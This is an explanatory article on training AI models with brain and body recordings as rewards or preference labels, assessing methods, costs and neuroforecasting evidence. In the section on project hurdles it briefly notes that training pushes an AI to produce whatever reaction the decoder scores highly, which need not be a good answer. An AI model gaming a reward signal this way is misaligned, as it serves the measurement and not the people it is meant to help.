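# Training AI on brain and body signals: methods, evidence and failure modes

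## What it means to train AI on brain and body signals

Some researchers train AI systems on recordings of people's brains and bodies, in addition to what those people say, write and choose. In a simple case, a volunteer wears an electroencephalography (EEG) cap, which has electrodes that measure voltage on the scalp, and reads two chatbot answers to the same question without clicking anything. A program called a decoder uses the recording to estimate which answer she reacted to more favorably and stores the result as "A is better than B". The chatbot's developers then train it to write more answers like A.

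The closest real example is *VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, a dataset for which 21 people judged pairs of answers from AI models that handle both images and text, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Information that people give off unintentionally like this is called implicit feedback. Advocates hope that it captures something clicks don't, or that it takes people less effort than clicking.

### How a preference changes a language model

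In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people click to choose the answer they prefer, and the recording replaces that click. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's question. Second, people compare the model's outputs, typically two answers to one prompt, and each comparison becomes a preference label. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score meant to represent human approval. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

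RLHF is now only one part of a language model's training after the initial stage. Lambert also describes instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Checkable answers can be graded without human reactions, so brain and body data fit most naturally into RLHF, where people's reactions define what counts as better.

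Developers fit the reward model by lowering a quantity called the pairwise loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the answer the person chose and $y_r$ the answer she rejected. The reward model $r_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives each answer a score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the gap between the two scores into a probability that a person would choose $y_c$. If the scores are equal, that probability is one half and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by two, so training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. Adding ten points to every score would not change the loss, because it depends only on the gap.

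Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the goal that RLHF already sets: earn a high reward, but pay a penalty, weighted by a number $\beta$, for drifting away from the original model. They worked out which language model would solve that problem perfectly for a given reward, and then ran the equation backwards to express the reward in terms of the model. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, an answer's reward comes out as

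$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the answer under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ its probability under the original. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the leftover term cancels. Developers can put this expression where $r_\theta$ stood in the pairwise loss and train the language model on the labels directly.

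Both methods use a label in the same way, whether it comes from a click or is estimated from an EEG recording. When the estimate is wrong, the training step favors the worse answer.

### What the instruments record, and how late

EEG measures the small voltages that arise when large numbers of neurons fire together. *Functional near-infrared spectroscopy*, a review of brain recording in neurology, describes its time resolution as finer than a millisecond, but the currents spread through the head before they reach the scalp, so it is hard to tell where they began. The delay between an event and the EEG response comes mostly from the brain, whose responses typically take a few hundred milliseconds to develop. The equipment is portable, and *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* rates it as relatively inexpensive for brain recording.

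Recording EEG still takes a good deal of time and effort from the wearer. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded ten people wearing 64-channel caps in sessions of about an hour and a half. Each person judged 130 AI-generated pictures as satisfying or not, in trials of roughly 28 seconds, with rests of about three minutes between blocks. Moving a finger also produces brain activity, so the team used only the signal from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the button press. They also discarded trials in which a person's verdict changed on a second look, and ended up with 100 prompt-and-picture pairs.

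Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes as active brain tissue draws in fresh blood. It locates activity far better than EEG and reaches deep structures, but it is slow. One image of the whole brain takes 1 to 4 seconds, according to *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment*, a survey by Oota, Chen and colleagues (2024). The blood also takes time to arrive, and *A conceptual space for EEG-based brain-computer interfaces* gives a time resolution of up to 8 seconds. A scanner can cost more than 100,000 euros and needs a large room, according to *Consumer Behaviour through the Eyes of Neurophysiological Measures*. The person inside has to lie still in a space that *Multimodal approaches to investigating neural dynamics in cognition and related clinical conditions* describes as cold and noisy, which makes fMRI impractical for people who label chatbot answers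 full time.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) also measures blood oxygen, but with light. Sources on the head shine near-infrared light through the skull, and detectors a few centimeters away measure how much comes back out. Sensitivity falls off beyond 1.5 to 2 centimeters beneath the skull, according to *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography*, so fNIRS can't measure deep regions. Hair and skin color can affect its accuracy, but people can wear it while sitting, standing or walking. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) fitted an fNIRS headband to 25 people who watched or steered simulated agents, and had to allow for a lag of 5 to 7 seconds.

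Signals from the eyes and body need less equipment. An eye tracker, usually an infrared camera pointed at the face, records gaze (where the eyes rest and for how long) almost in real time. The same camera can measure pupil size, which changes more slowly. In *Unexpected arousal modulates the influence of sensory noise on confidence*, an experiment on perception, average pupil size peaked about 2.1 seconds into the measurement, and heart rate reached its lowest point at about 1.9 seconds. Pupils also respond to light, so experimenters have to keep screen brightness steady. A sensor that shines infrared light into a fingertip is enough to measure heart rate. *The many faces of sorrow* looked for heart responses up to five seconds after a stimulus ended.

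Skin conductance rises when a person sweats. Two electrodes apply a small voltage across the skin, and changes in the current show changes in sweat. *Emotion, attention and stress regulation as markers of resilience*, a study of soldiers, looked for responses that began 1 to 4 seconds after a startling event. *Neither Threat of Shock nor Acute Psychosocial Stress Affects Ambiguity Attitudes*, in which each participant made 240 gambling choices, measured pupil size instead because a skin response takes about 8 seconds to recover and a pupil response takes 1 to 3. This cut the session roughly in half. A wristband is easy to wear, but electrodes on the fingers or hand generally give a cleaner signal because the skin there has more sweat glands, as *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment* explains.

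Facial expression is the cheapest of these signals to record. A webcam films the face and software classifies the movement. The delay is the time the face takes to react, often a second or less. But Santaniello and colleagues point out that some of these systems require people to adjust their expressions or gestures on purpose, which makes the feedback hardly implicit.

### Reward, label or target

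Researchers put these recordings to three main uses, and the uses call for quite different things from the signal.

Brain and body signals can serve as a reward for an agent, a program or robot that acts step by step and learns from the rewards that follow. A person watches the agent, and a decoder converts her reaction into a number. Many of these systems rely on the error-related potential, a brief EEG response that occurs after a person notices a mistake, including one made by a machine. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to carry objects around obstacles, using decoded brain responses to supply frequent rewards where the task alone would supply few. Delay matters most in this setting. An agent in a video game may take dozens of actions before the person's blood oxygen responds to the first, so researchers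 have to decide which action prompted the response. Santaniello and colleagues generally cut their recordings into windows of 5 to 7 seconds, about as long as the lag, and gave each window the label that applied at its end.

A signal used as a preference label can arrive late without much harm, because the two answers don't change, but it must distinguish the better answer from the worse one. In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) described a procedure that works directly with DPO. They trained a decoder on EEG recordings for which the right preference was already known, using the pairwise loss given above with the decoder in place of the reward model. They then used the decoder to score other recordings, labeled the higher-scoring text in each pair as "chosen", and ran DPO on the resulting pairs. The decoder still needs explicit labels for training, so this method reduces labeling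 only if the decoder can then label a much larger set of recordings without them.

Zhang and colleagues' picture generator is a borderline case. Their decoder estimates whether the viewer is satisfied. If it outputs "no", the system rewrites the prompt and tries again, but the generator's parameters never change.

The remaining use compares a language model's internal activity (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) with brain recordings. A person listens to a story in a scanner, and the model processes the same story. Researchers then fit a simple mathematical map from the model's internal activity to the brain recording. The map's accuracy on new material is called the model's brain predictivity. In brain-tuning, researchers also adjust the model itself so that its internal activity predicts the recordings better. The recordings don't rate sentences as good or bad, so any benefit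 has to come from the internal activity becoming more like a brain's, and researchers have to demonstrate that benefit separately.

Many researchers call brain predictivity "brain alignment", as Oota and colleagues do in the title of their survey. In AI safety, alignment means the fit between an AI's behavior and human values or intentions, and a model could score well on one kind of alignment and badly on the other.

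### From robots to chatbots

Researchers first used brain signals in AI training as rewards. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) traces this use to Iturrate and colleagues, who trained a robot on EEG-derived rewards in 2010. Similar work continued through the following decade, including *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020). Vision researchers began using brain data in the late 2010s. Donoso cites Spampinato and colleagues (2017), who applied it to deep learning, and Fong and colleagues (2018), who applied it to older machine-learning methods.

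At least one study from this early period used a language model. In 2019 Schwartz and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, which Google had released the year before, on fMRI and magnetoencephalography (MEG) data. MEG records the brain's magnetic fields. According to *Can Brain Signals Reveal Inner Alignment with Human Languages?* (2022), the relationships they found carried over from one participant to another.

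The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made RLHF famous, and RLHF gave researchers a standard way to train models on new sources of preferences. They tried gaze first. Harada and Oseki report that in 2024 Kiegeland and colleagues used eye-tracking in DPO, and Lopez-Cardona and colleagues built a reward model with artificially generated gaze data. That year, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues included fine-tuning on brain data in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, but conceded that many of the proposals they reviewed were in "embryonic form". EEG labels for language models followed in 2025, and the datasets of Zhang and colleagues and VLFEEDBACK-EEG in 2026.

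Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company in Lausanne, proposes extending this approach to large general-purpose models, using brain data for both their reward and their step-by-step reasoning. By his own account, such models are not currently trained on brain recordings, and the experiments so far are small. The studies described here had tens of participants at most.

### What a project has to get through

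A team building the chatbot from the opening example would first have to ask whether the recording adds any information beyond the volunteer's stated preference. If it might, the team needs to know what the signal means. A strong response to answer A could reflect approval, surprise, or the effort of reading a long sentence.

The decoder may predict the volunteer's preferences well while relying mostly on eye movements or the wording of the answers rather than brain activity. The team would have to rule that out, then test whether the decoder still works on the same volunteer a week later and on someone whose data wasn't used to train it. Even an accurate decoder may be useless for collecting labels in bulk if it needs an hour of fresh calibration for every person and every session.

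This should come before choosing a training method and comparing the result with what ordinary clicks would have achieved. Once something of value depends on the recording, people have a reason to control or fake their responses. Training also pushes the AI to produce whatever reaction the decoder scores highly, and a good answer may not be the easiest way to produce that reaction.

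## Deciding whether brain data adds anything to asking people

The two most complete arguments for training AI on brain data come from Donoso and from Mineault and colleagues. Both accept that asking people is usually cheaper, so both have to explain what brain recordings would add.

### Two proposals

Donoso starts from the fact that everything a person says, writes or clicks originates in her brain. He calls brain activity $B(t)$ and observable actions $A(t)$, and treats $A(t)$ as a projection of $B(t)$, as a shadow is a projection of a solid object. Today's language models learn from $A(t)$. A brain recording, $B^*(t)$, only approximates $B(t)$, but Donoso hypothesizes that it contains information that doesn't show up in behavior, such as an annotator's hesitation or the alternatives she considered.

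His first method, "reinforcement learning from human brain", keeps the usual RLHF procedure and adds one term to the quantity that training maximizes:

$$r + \alpha b - \beta d$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for an answer and $d$ is the drift from the original model, which RLHF already penalizes. The new term, $b$, is derived from the annotator's brain activity as she evaluates the answer, and $\alpha$ sets how much it counts. Donoso would calculate $b$ from activity in regions that respond to reward and value, such as the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. During training the language model writes many answers that no annotator sees, so a second model would have to predict the brain's response to those. He also suggests a milder use, which is to weight the annotator's rating by her confidence, as estimated from the brain signal.

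The second method, "chain of thought from human brain", applies to step-by-step reasoning. The person reads a problem, the reasoning so far and a candidate next step, and training maximizes

$$r - \beta d - \gamma u$$

This time $r$ scores the step by people's stated choices, and $d$ is again the drift. The new term, $u$, weighted by $\gamma$, comes from activity in brain regions involved in cognitive control and lowers the score of steps that appear unreliable. If every candidate step scores badly, the system could go back and try a different approach. Donoso concedes that hard reasoning can take hours or days, far longer than a recording session, and that lessons from short problems may not apply to longer ones.

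He has tested neither method, and his employer, Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, works in the field he is promoting. The projection argument shows only that a complete record of the brain would contain at least as much information as behavior does, and nobody has such a record. An EEG trace and a click each reflect only part of what the brain is doing, and the click may well be more informative.

Mineault and colleagues present brain data as a form of process supervision, which means training a model on the steps toward an answer as well as the answer itself, for example by grading each line of a mathematical proof. Collecting such grades is slow and expensive, and people often can't explain how they reached a decision. A brain recording follows the decision as it unfolds. They suggest that a language model could generate hidden "brain tokens" before it writes, the way reasoning models produce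 scratch work. They expect this to take tens of hours of recording per person, and ideally hundreds.

Before anyone pays for that, they want to see a case where brain data beats behavioral data. They say it could if behavior can't supply the information, or if brain data delivers more bits per dollar. Their candidates for the first condition include split-second reactions in driving, moral judgments, and motives that a person's behavior may hide. Donoso adopts the same two conditions.

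### Bits per second and bits per label

To test the cost condition, Mineault and colleagues collected the best reported information rates for many recording methods and compared them with the rates for speech and other behavior. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

| Channel | Task | Bits per second |
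|---|---|---|
| Speech | Talking | about 39 |
| Overt behavior | Various | about 10 |
| EEG with flickering targets | Spelling | 16.86 |
| Electrodes inside the brain | Decoding speech | 13.33 |
| fMRI | Decoding text | 6.95 |
| EEG without flickering targets | Spelling | 1.31 |
| fNIRS | Telling three mental states apart | 0.078 |

Implanted electrodes can reportedly match the 10 bits per second of overt behavior, and fMRI reportedly comes within a factor of two. The fNIRS figure comes from a study that combined fNIRS with EEG, so fNIRS alone might do worse.

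Most of these rates measure how quickly a cooperative person can send a message through the equipment. In the fastest EEG spellers, each character on the screen flickers in its own pattern. The user stares at the one she wants, her visual cortex follows the flicker, and the computer works out which character it was. She is deliberately and repeatedly using a code that engineers designed, whereas an annotator comparing two chatbot answers has no such code. The annotator's reaction may spread over half a minute, and the developers want to know only whether she prefers A or B, which is at most one bit. Mineault and colleagues themselves set the flicker results aside as less relevant to training AI.

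The fMRI figure looks more promising because those participants only listened, but it measures information about what they heard, not what they preferred. *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?* (Antonello, Tang and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of three people who had each heard about 20 hours of podcast stories. It measured how well a decoder could pick out the passage a person was hearing from more than 140,000 others. For one of the three, each two-second scan supplied an estimated 13.9 bits, or 6.95 bits per second. Chatbot developers already know which answer an annotator is reading because they put it on her screen, so bits that identify the text are useless to them as a preference label.

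A better unit is the information in one label. If both answers are equally likely to be the better one, and errors are equally likely in either direction, a label that is right with probability $p$ carries

$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. A coin flip carries none and a perfect label carries one. Suppose a decoder is right 67% of the time and a click 73%, where "right" means matching the verdict the annotator would reach after careful thought. Both percentages are assumptions for the sake of the example. The brain reading then carries about 0.085 bit and the click about 0.16, so the team needs nearly two readings to learn what one click would tell it. In trials of 28 seconds, like those in Zhang and colleagues' picture experiment, the decoder would deliver 0.003 bit per second. That is less than a two-thousandth of the fMRI rate in the table.

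Brain data compares even worse once cost is included. Mineault and colleagues attribute fMRI's high running cost to its dedicated rooms, technicians and coolant but don't give an hourly price, and Donoso rates each method's cost only as low, medium or high. Recording an annotator still costs more per hour than having her click, because she needs her wage either way. Participants in *When Brain Beats Behavior* (Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 2017) earned $20 an hour plus a $5 stake, not counting spending on the scanner and its staff. If recording only doubled an annotator's hourly cost, she would have to make nearly four times as many comparisons per hour to match clicking in bits per dollar.

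Donoso reasonably replies that we could keep the click, add an EEG headset to a session that is happening anyway, and count only the extra expense. With the accuracies above, and if the two sources make independent errors, the EEG reading adds about 0.067 bit to the click, while a click from a second annotator would add about 0.126. The headset is therefore better value if it costs less than roughly half as much as the second click, which seems possible for a cheap and comfortable one. But Donoso's own comparison of methods lists EEG as covering only the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and the ventral striatum lies beneath it.

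All of this assumes we know how often the decoder is right. Teams often have only clicks to score it against, and a decoder that matches clicks 67% of the time could be much worse than the click or much better. If it has learned to predict the click, including the click's mistakes, and adds independent errors of its own, it is right about 58% of the time and carries 0.018 bit of information. If it has instead learned to predict the underlying preference, and the click's mistakes arise only in the act of clicking, it is right about 87% of the time and carries 0.44 bit, nearly three times as much as the click. Donoso in effect assumes the second case. To find out which case holds, researchers need to check the decoder against something other than the click.

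### Forecasting a crowd from a few brains

Neuroforecasting offers such a check. Researchers record a small group's brain activity and test whether it forecasts what a much larger population does. Genevsky and colleagues scanned 30 people as they looked at 36 documentary projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and decided whether to fund each one, knowing that one decision would count for real money. Weeks later, 18 of the projects had reached their funding goal. Predictions based on the group's choices and ratings were 52.9% accurate, no better than chance. Accuracy was 59.1% using activity in a few brain regions chosen in advance, and 67% using a classifier trained on the whole brain. In a second study, with 32 people and another 36 projects, accuracy was 55.8% using behavior and 61.1% using the chosen regions.

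These margins are small. In the second study, 22 of the 36 projects failed, so forecasting failure every time would also have scored 61.1%. The team tested its result against 50%. In the first study, 83% of projects illustrated with a face succeeded, compared with 17% of those illustrated with a place. Predicting success for faces, predicting failure for places and guessing on the rest would have scored about 72%, though nobody could have known that rule beforehand. Regressions that adjusted for the type of image provide stronger evidence. In both studies, activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum that responds to anticipated reward, was still associated with success.

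The result was reversed for the scanned people's own choices. In the first study, ratings classified those choices with 86.4% accuracy, compared with 57.8% for activity in the selected brain regions. Combining them gave 85.7%, so the brain data added nothing. The ratings had an advantage because participants gave them after choosing and may have wanted them to match their choices. There was no sign here that brain activity identifies a person's preference better than asking them does, though whether it can identify one person's preference at all is a separate question.

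Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, offer the explanation that the accumbens reflects an early emotional reaction that many people share, while a choice also includes considerations specific to the person choosing. To test this, they used existing scans of 32 people who had judged Kickstarter projects and 33 who had watched YouTube videos, and recruited new online groups of 2,956 and 992 people to judge the same projects and videos, respectively. Activity in the accumbens and medial prefrontal cortex together explained 25% of the variation in the online group's preferences for projects and 22% for videos. The scanned groups' choices explained 10% and 0.5%.

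They then split the online groups by how closely people resembled the scanned participants in age, education and other characteristics. Among the most similar quarter in the Kickstarter experiment, the scanned group's choices explained 19% of the variation, its brain activity explained 21%, and the two together explained 36%. So part of the advantage of brain data came from asking an unrepresentative group. Finding better-matched people would have been an alternative to scanning for the Kickstarter projects, but not for the videos, where choices didn't predict preferences even in the best-matched quarter. A larger survey might not have solved the problem either, because the online groups' preferences correlated only weakly with what had happened on the real websites, at 0.12 for projects and 0.24 for videos.

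Other teams have reported similar results using different brain regions. Genevsky and colleagues recount that Falk and colleagues used activity in the medial prefrontal cortex in 2012 to forecast how many calls health advertisements would prompt. In the Kickstarter studies, that region predicted individual choices but failed to forecast the market. In *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics*, Stallen, Borg and Knutson (2021) found in a first experiment with 34 people that accumbens activity forecast the direction of stock prices and anterior insula activity forecast reversals. The insula result held in a second, preregistered experiment with 39 people and different stocks. This preregistered result is stronger evidence than the others, because researchers who can choose a region after seeing the data are more likely to find one that appears to work by chance.

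The EEG evidence has the same weakness, and its studies tested fewer items. Dmochowski, Bezdek and colleagues (2014), in *Audience preferences are predicted by temporal reliability of neural processing*, measured how similarly viewers' brains responded to television programs. This similarity predicted the wider audience's ratings more accurately than it predicted the ratings of the viewers who were recorded. *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data* (2026) tested a measure of this kind on funding pitches, but the measure failed, with a correlation of 0.13. A different EEG measure correlated with the money raised at 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the viewers' stated predictions. But the reported p-values imply only about 14 pitches, too few to establish that 0.66 is better than 0.46. Kislov, Gorin and colleagues (2022), in *Central EEG Beta/Alpha Ratio Predicts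 the Population-Wide Efficiency of Advertisements*, used the decisions of 291,301 internet users, but those users saw only 10 banners.

A strong brain response can also be a sign that a message will do worse. *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources* (Schmälzle, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) found that advertisements in an anti-smoking campaign drew fewer clicks when they evoked brain patterns resembling negative emotion and vividness.

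The largest test so far, *Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (Scholz, Chan and colleagues, 2025), supports the general finding. It pooled the raw data of 16 fMRI studies, with 572 participants and 739 messages, and linked brain activity to how well messages worked, both on the people in the scanner and on large groups outside it. Several of the researchers had run earlier neuroforecasting studies, so this isn't an independent replication. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick*, the team can't yet explain why the link is stronger in some settings than in others.

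For a chatbot developer, this is evidence that a small group's brain activity can contain information that the group's choices don't reveal. But that information is about what will be popular, and a popular answer may still be wrong. None of these studies tested the moral judgments or hidden motives that Mineault and colleagues had in mind.

The method also needs many people per item. Genevsky and colleagues estimate that 20 to 25 are enough, which is a small sample for a market forecast but a large one for a preference label. Each Kickstarter participant spent about ten minutes on 36 projects, so 25 people need about four hours of scanning in total. At that pace, 10,000 chatbot answers would take about 1,100 hours, not counting the time to get people in and out of the scanner. Developers could scan people on a small share of the answers and train a model to predict the response to the rest,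 as Donoso suggests, but they would then have to show that its predictions still contain the information that the clicks missed.

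## Working out what a signal says about a preference

Genevsky and colleagues interpret activity in the nucleus accumbens as an early emotional reaction that many people share. They inferred the emotion, since the scanner measured only blood oxygen. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference, which means reasoning from brain activity to the mental state that presumably caused it. Any project that turns a brain recording into a preference label relies on the same kind of reasoning.

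### From activity back to a mental state

Most imaging experiments reason in the opposite direction. Researchers put people in a known state, for example by having them read sentences, and see which regions become active. But even if reading always activates a region, activity there doesn't prove that someone is reading, because other things may activate it too. Bayes' rule gives the probability that she is:

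$$P(S \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(A \mid S)\,P(S) + P(A \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)}$$

Here $S$ is the mental state and $A$ is the activity. $P(S)$, the prior, is how likely the state was before anyone looked at the recording. $P(A \mid S)$ is how often the activity occurs when the state is present, which ordinary experiments measure. $P(A \mid \text{not } S)$ is how often the activity occurs when the state is absent, which researchers often don't know.

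*Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) estimated how strongly activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe long associated with language, indicates that a task involves language. It used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 comparisons from published imaging studies. The region was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19.1%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that didn't (8.5%). If we start with a 50% probability that a task involves language, seeing the activity raises it to 69%. The odds go up by a factor of 2.3, and by a common convention anything under 3 is weak evidence. A 50% starting point is also generous, since only 27% of the comparisons in the database involved language. Starting from 27%, the activity raises the probability to just 45%.

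Smaller regions did better. Poldrack got a factor of 4.5 from a cube 4 millimeters wide and 1.7 from one 40 millimeters wide. This is discouraging for EEG, which mixes activity from large parts of the brain.

Nobody has measured how often the ventral striatum responds to chatbot answers that a person values and how often it responds to answers they don't, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the region responds to 60% of the answers an annotator values and to 30% of those she doesn't, perhaps because some of them are funny or surprising. If she values half of all answers, activity raises the probability that she values this one from 50% to 67%. Reducing the 30% to 10%, by removing other causes of the activity, would raise it to 86%. If she values only one answer in five, the original rates give a probability of 33%, so she still probably doesn't value the answer. When she compares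 answers in pairs instead, developers can shuffle the order to keep the prior probability that she prefers the first answer at 50%.

### The iPhone study

In 2011 the branding consultant Martin Lindstrom told readers of the *New York Times* that they literally loved their iPhones. He and a neuromarketing firm had scanned the brains of 16 people aged 18 to 25 while playing them sounds and videos of a ringing, vibrating iPhone. The scans showed activity in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. Lindstrom associated this region with love and compassion, and concluded that the participants loved their phones.

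In a reply to the New York Times, a group of neuroscientists objected that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain-imaging studies, and that studies of decision-making link it more often to negative emotions than to positive ones. The newspaper shortened the reply, but Poldrack (2011) published the full text in *NYT Letter to the Editor*. Scientific American's *Suspect Science* counted 45 signatories.

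That one-third figure limits how much anyone could learn from the scan. Bayes' rule can also be written as $P(S \mid A) = P(S) \times P(A \mid S)/P(A)$, and $P(A \mid S)$ can't exceed 1. If $P(A)$ is one third, activity can at most triple the probability of love, even if love always activates the insula. Someone who thought before the scan that there was a 2% chance the participants loved their phones should raise that to 6% at most. The limit is rough because the figure comes from published studies, whose mix of tasks may not resemble everyday life.

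Yarkoni (2011), in *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging*, gave a more ordinary explanation, which is that sudden sights and sounds attract attention, and the insula responds to almost anything that attracts attention. A reader of his post added that a ringing phone usually means a person is calling. Even if the scan had detected love, it might have been love for the caller. A chatbot developer would face the same problem if an annotator responded warmly to an answer that mentioned her home town.

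Others have interpreted activity in the same region, the insula, very differently. Poldrack, in *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, quotes an earlier piece about politicians in which insula activity was taken as a sign of disgust at the presidential candidate John Edwards. Scientists replied to that piece in the *Times* in 2007. *Neuromarketing and consumer neuroscience*, a review written for neurologists, associates the insula with anticipating loss, pain or punishment.

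The letter's signers weren't opposed to predicting choices from brain activity. They included Brian Knutson, whose neuroforecasting experiments appear above, and Paul Glimcher, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel, who worked on the two choice experiments described below.

### Other causes of each signal

Activity in the ventral striatum is the best candidate for a measure of value. *Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) reports that over 200 datasets link activity there and in the medial prefrontal cortex to the value people place on things, however economists measure it. But those studies mainly show that valued things activate the region. Poldrack cites researchers who instead inferred value from activity. They found more striatal activity in rats during the suckling of pups than after a dose of cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding. In people, an unexpected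 reward can also produce a strong response, so a good joke in a wrong answer might activate the striatum more than a correct answer that the reader expected.

Insula activity can increase with both very good and very bad outcomes, which suggests that it reflects how much an outcome matters to a person, whether the outcome is good or bad. It could help a developer find answers that provoked a reaction, but a preference label has to identify which answer was better.

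Donoso's second method penalizes reasoning steps that activate brain regions involved in cognitive control. One such region is the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain's midline. Many papers took activity there as a sign of mental conflict, but *When fixing problems kills personal development* recounts later work showing that effort produces it even without conflict. A penalty based on this region could therefore lower the score of a step that is correct but hard to follow.

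The P300, an EEG response about 300 milliseconds or more after a stimulus, is larger when the stimulus is rare or relevant to the viewer's task. An annotator may produce a large P300 when she finds a factual error if she was told to look for errors, or when she reads a good joke if she was told to look for good jokes. The response suggests that she noticed something unusual or something she was looking for, so the developer needs to know her instructions to interpret it.

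Error-related potentials seem closer to disapproval, since they follow a mistake that the person has noticed. In many experiments, though, the machine makes mistakes on only a minority of trials, so the mistakes are also surprising. Making mistakes common, or adding rare but welcome outcomes, would help separate disapproval from surprise. Alarms from a decoder also become less reliable as mistakes become rarer. Suppose a decoder detects 80% of a robot's mistakes and raises a false alarm on 20% of its correct moves. If the robot makes mistakes on a fifth of its moves, half of the alarms are correct. If training reduces mistakes to 2% of moves, only about one alarm in 13 is correct, even though the decoder's detection and false-alarm rates haven't changed.

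Pupils widen with interest, but also with mental effort, pleasant or unpleasant excitement, and dim light. A long answer in black text makes a white screen slightly darker than a short one does, and it takes more effort to read. A reader's pupils might therefore be wider during the long answer for reasons unrelated to liking it.

### Fixing the task and training a decoder

Florian Hutzler argued in a 2014 paper that critics had been too hard on reverse inference. He held that the relevant rate is how often a region becomes active without the mental state *in the task at hand*, and that a region with many functions may perform only one of them in a given task. Poldrack accepted this analysis in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?* (2013), a response to the version of Hutzler's paper already online. But he objected that neuroscientists rarely use the inference this way and mostly turn to it when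 they don't know what to expect.

Preference labeling fits Hutzler's condition better than most neuroscience does, because the developer sets the task and can repeat it thousands of times. The developer can also match the two answers for length and brightness and give every annotator the same instructions, but has less control over what the answers are about. One pair may be about tax law and the next about a bereavement, and strong reactions to them will have different causes.

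Another reply is to use the whole pattern of activity instead of interpreting regions one at a time. A multivariate decoder is trained on that pattern and the preference the person stated on each trial, and learns to estimate $P(S \mid A)$ directly. This avoids having to look up how often the insula is active in other experiments, and a combination of regions may be much more specific than any of them alone.

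The decoder's estimate is still a reverse inference, as *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (2025) points out, so it could be wrong if the same pattern can accompany a different mental state. The estimate also applies only to conditions like those in the training data. If annotators preferred the more surprising answer in most training pairs, a decoder could do well by detecting surprise, then fail on pairs where the surprising answer is worse.

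Behavior can supply further evidence. Poldrack gives the example of a study by Greene and colleagues, which found that brain activity differed between personal moral dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others, and impersonal ones. They took this as a sign that personal dilemmas engage emotion more. They also found that people who approved of the act in a personal dilemma took longer to answer than those who didn't, while in impersonal dilemmas those who didn't approve took longer. Poldrack thinks the scans and response times together make a stronger case than the scans alone. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) argues that the scans are unconvincing because the regions involved also do many other things.

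### Predicting choices from people who weren't choosing

Two fMRI experiments tested whether brain activity recorded while people just looked at things could predict what they would later choose. A signal like this might let people label AI training data by reading it, without deliberately judging it.

Levy and colleagues published the earlier study in 2011, and Webb and colleagues later reanalyzed it. Twelve people looked at 20 items while in a scanner, including DVDs, CDs, stationery and lottery tickets. Afterwards they chose between every possible pair of items, twice. The researchers ranked each person's items by how strongly they had activated the medial prefrontal cortex or the striatum, and predicted that the person would choose the higher-ranked item in each pair. The predictions were right 56% of the time using the prefrontal region and 55% using the striatum. Predictions using a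 visual region were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Limiting the test to items that people knew but didn't own raised accuracy to only 57% for the prefrontal region and 58% for the striatum.

The prediction rate reached 83% for items at opposite ends of the ranking, but this figure comes from only about 24 choices, because a ranking of 20 items has one such pair and 12 people each chose twice. When people saw the same pair again, they repeated their own choice 90.7% of the time, so asking someone once predicted their next choice far better than scanning them did.

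Webb and colleagues blame much of the weak performance on error in measuring brain activity. Participants consistently chose lotteries with larger prizes over one with a $10 prize. A standard model using their brain activity predicted that larger prizes would increase demand by only 2% to 5%, and correcting for measurement error raised this to roughly 10% to 20%. Even with the correction, brain activity barely matched the items' prices and quality ratings as a predictor of choice. Combining all three worked better, which suggests that the scans contained some information about the individual. The team estimated that the dataset cost roughly $50,000 to produce.

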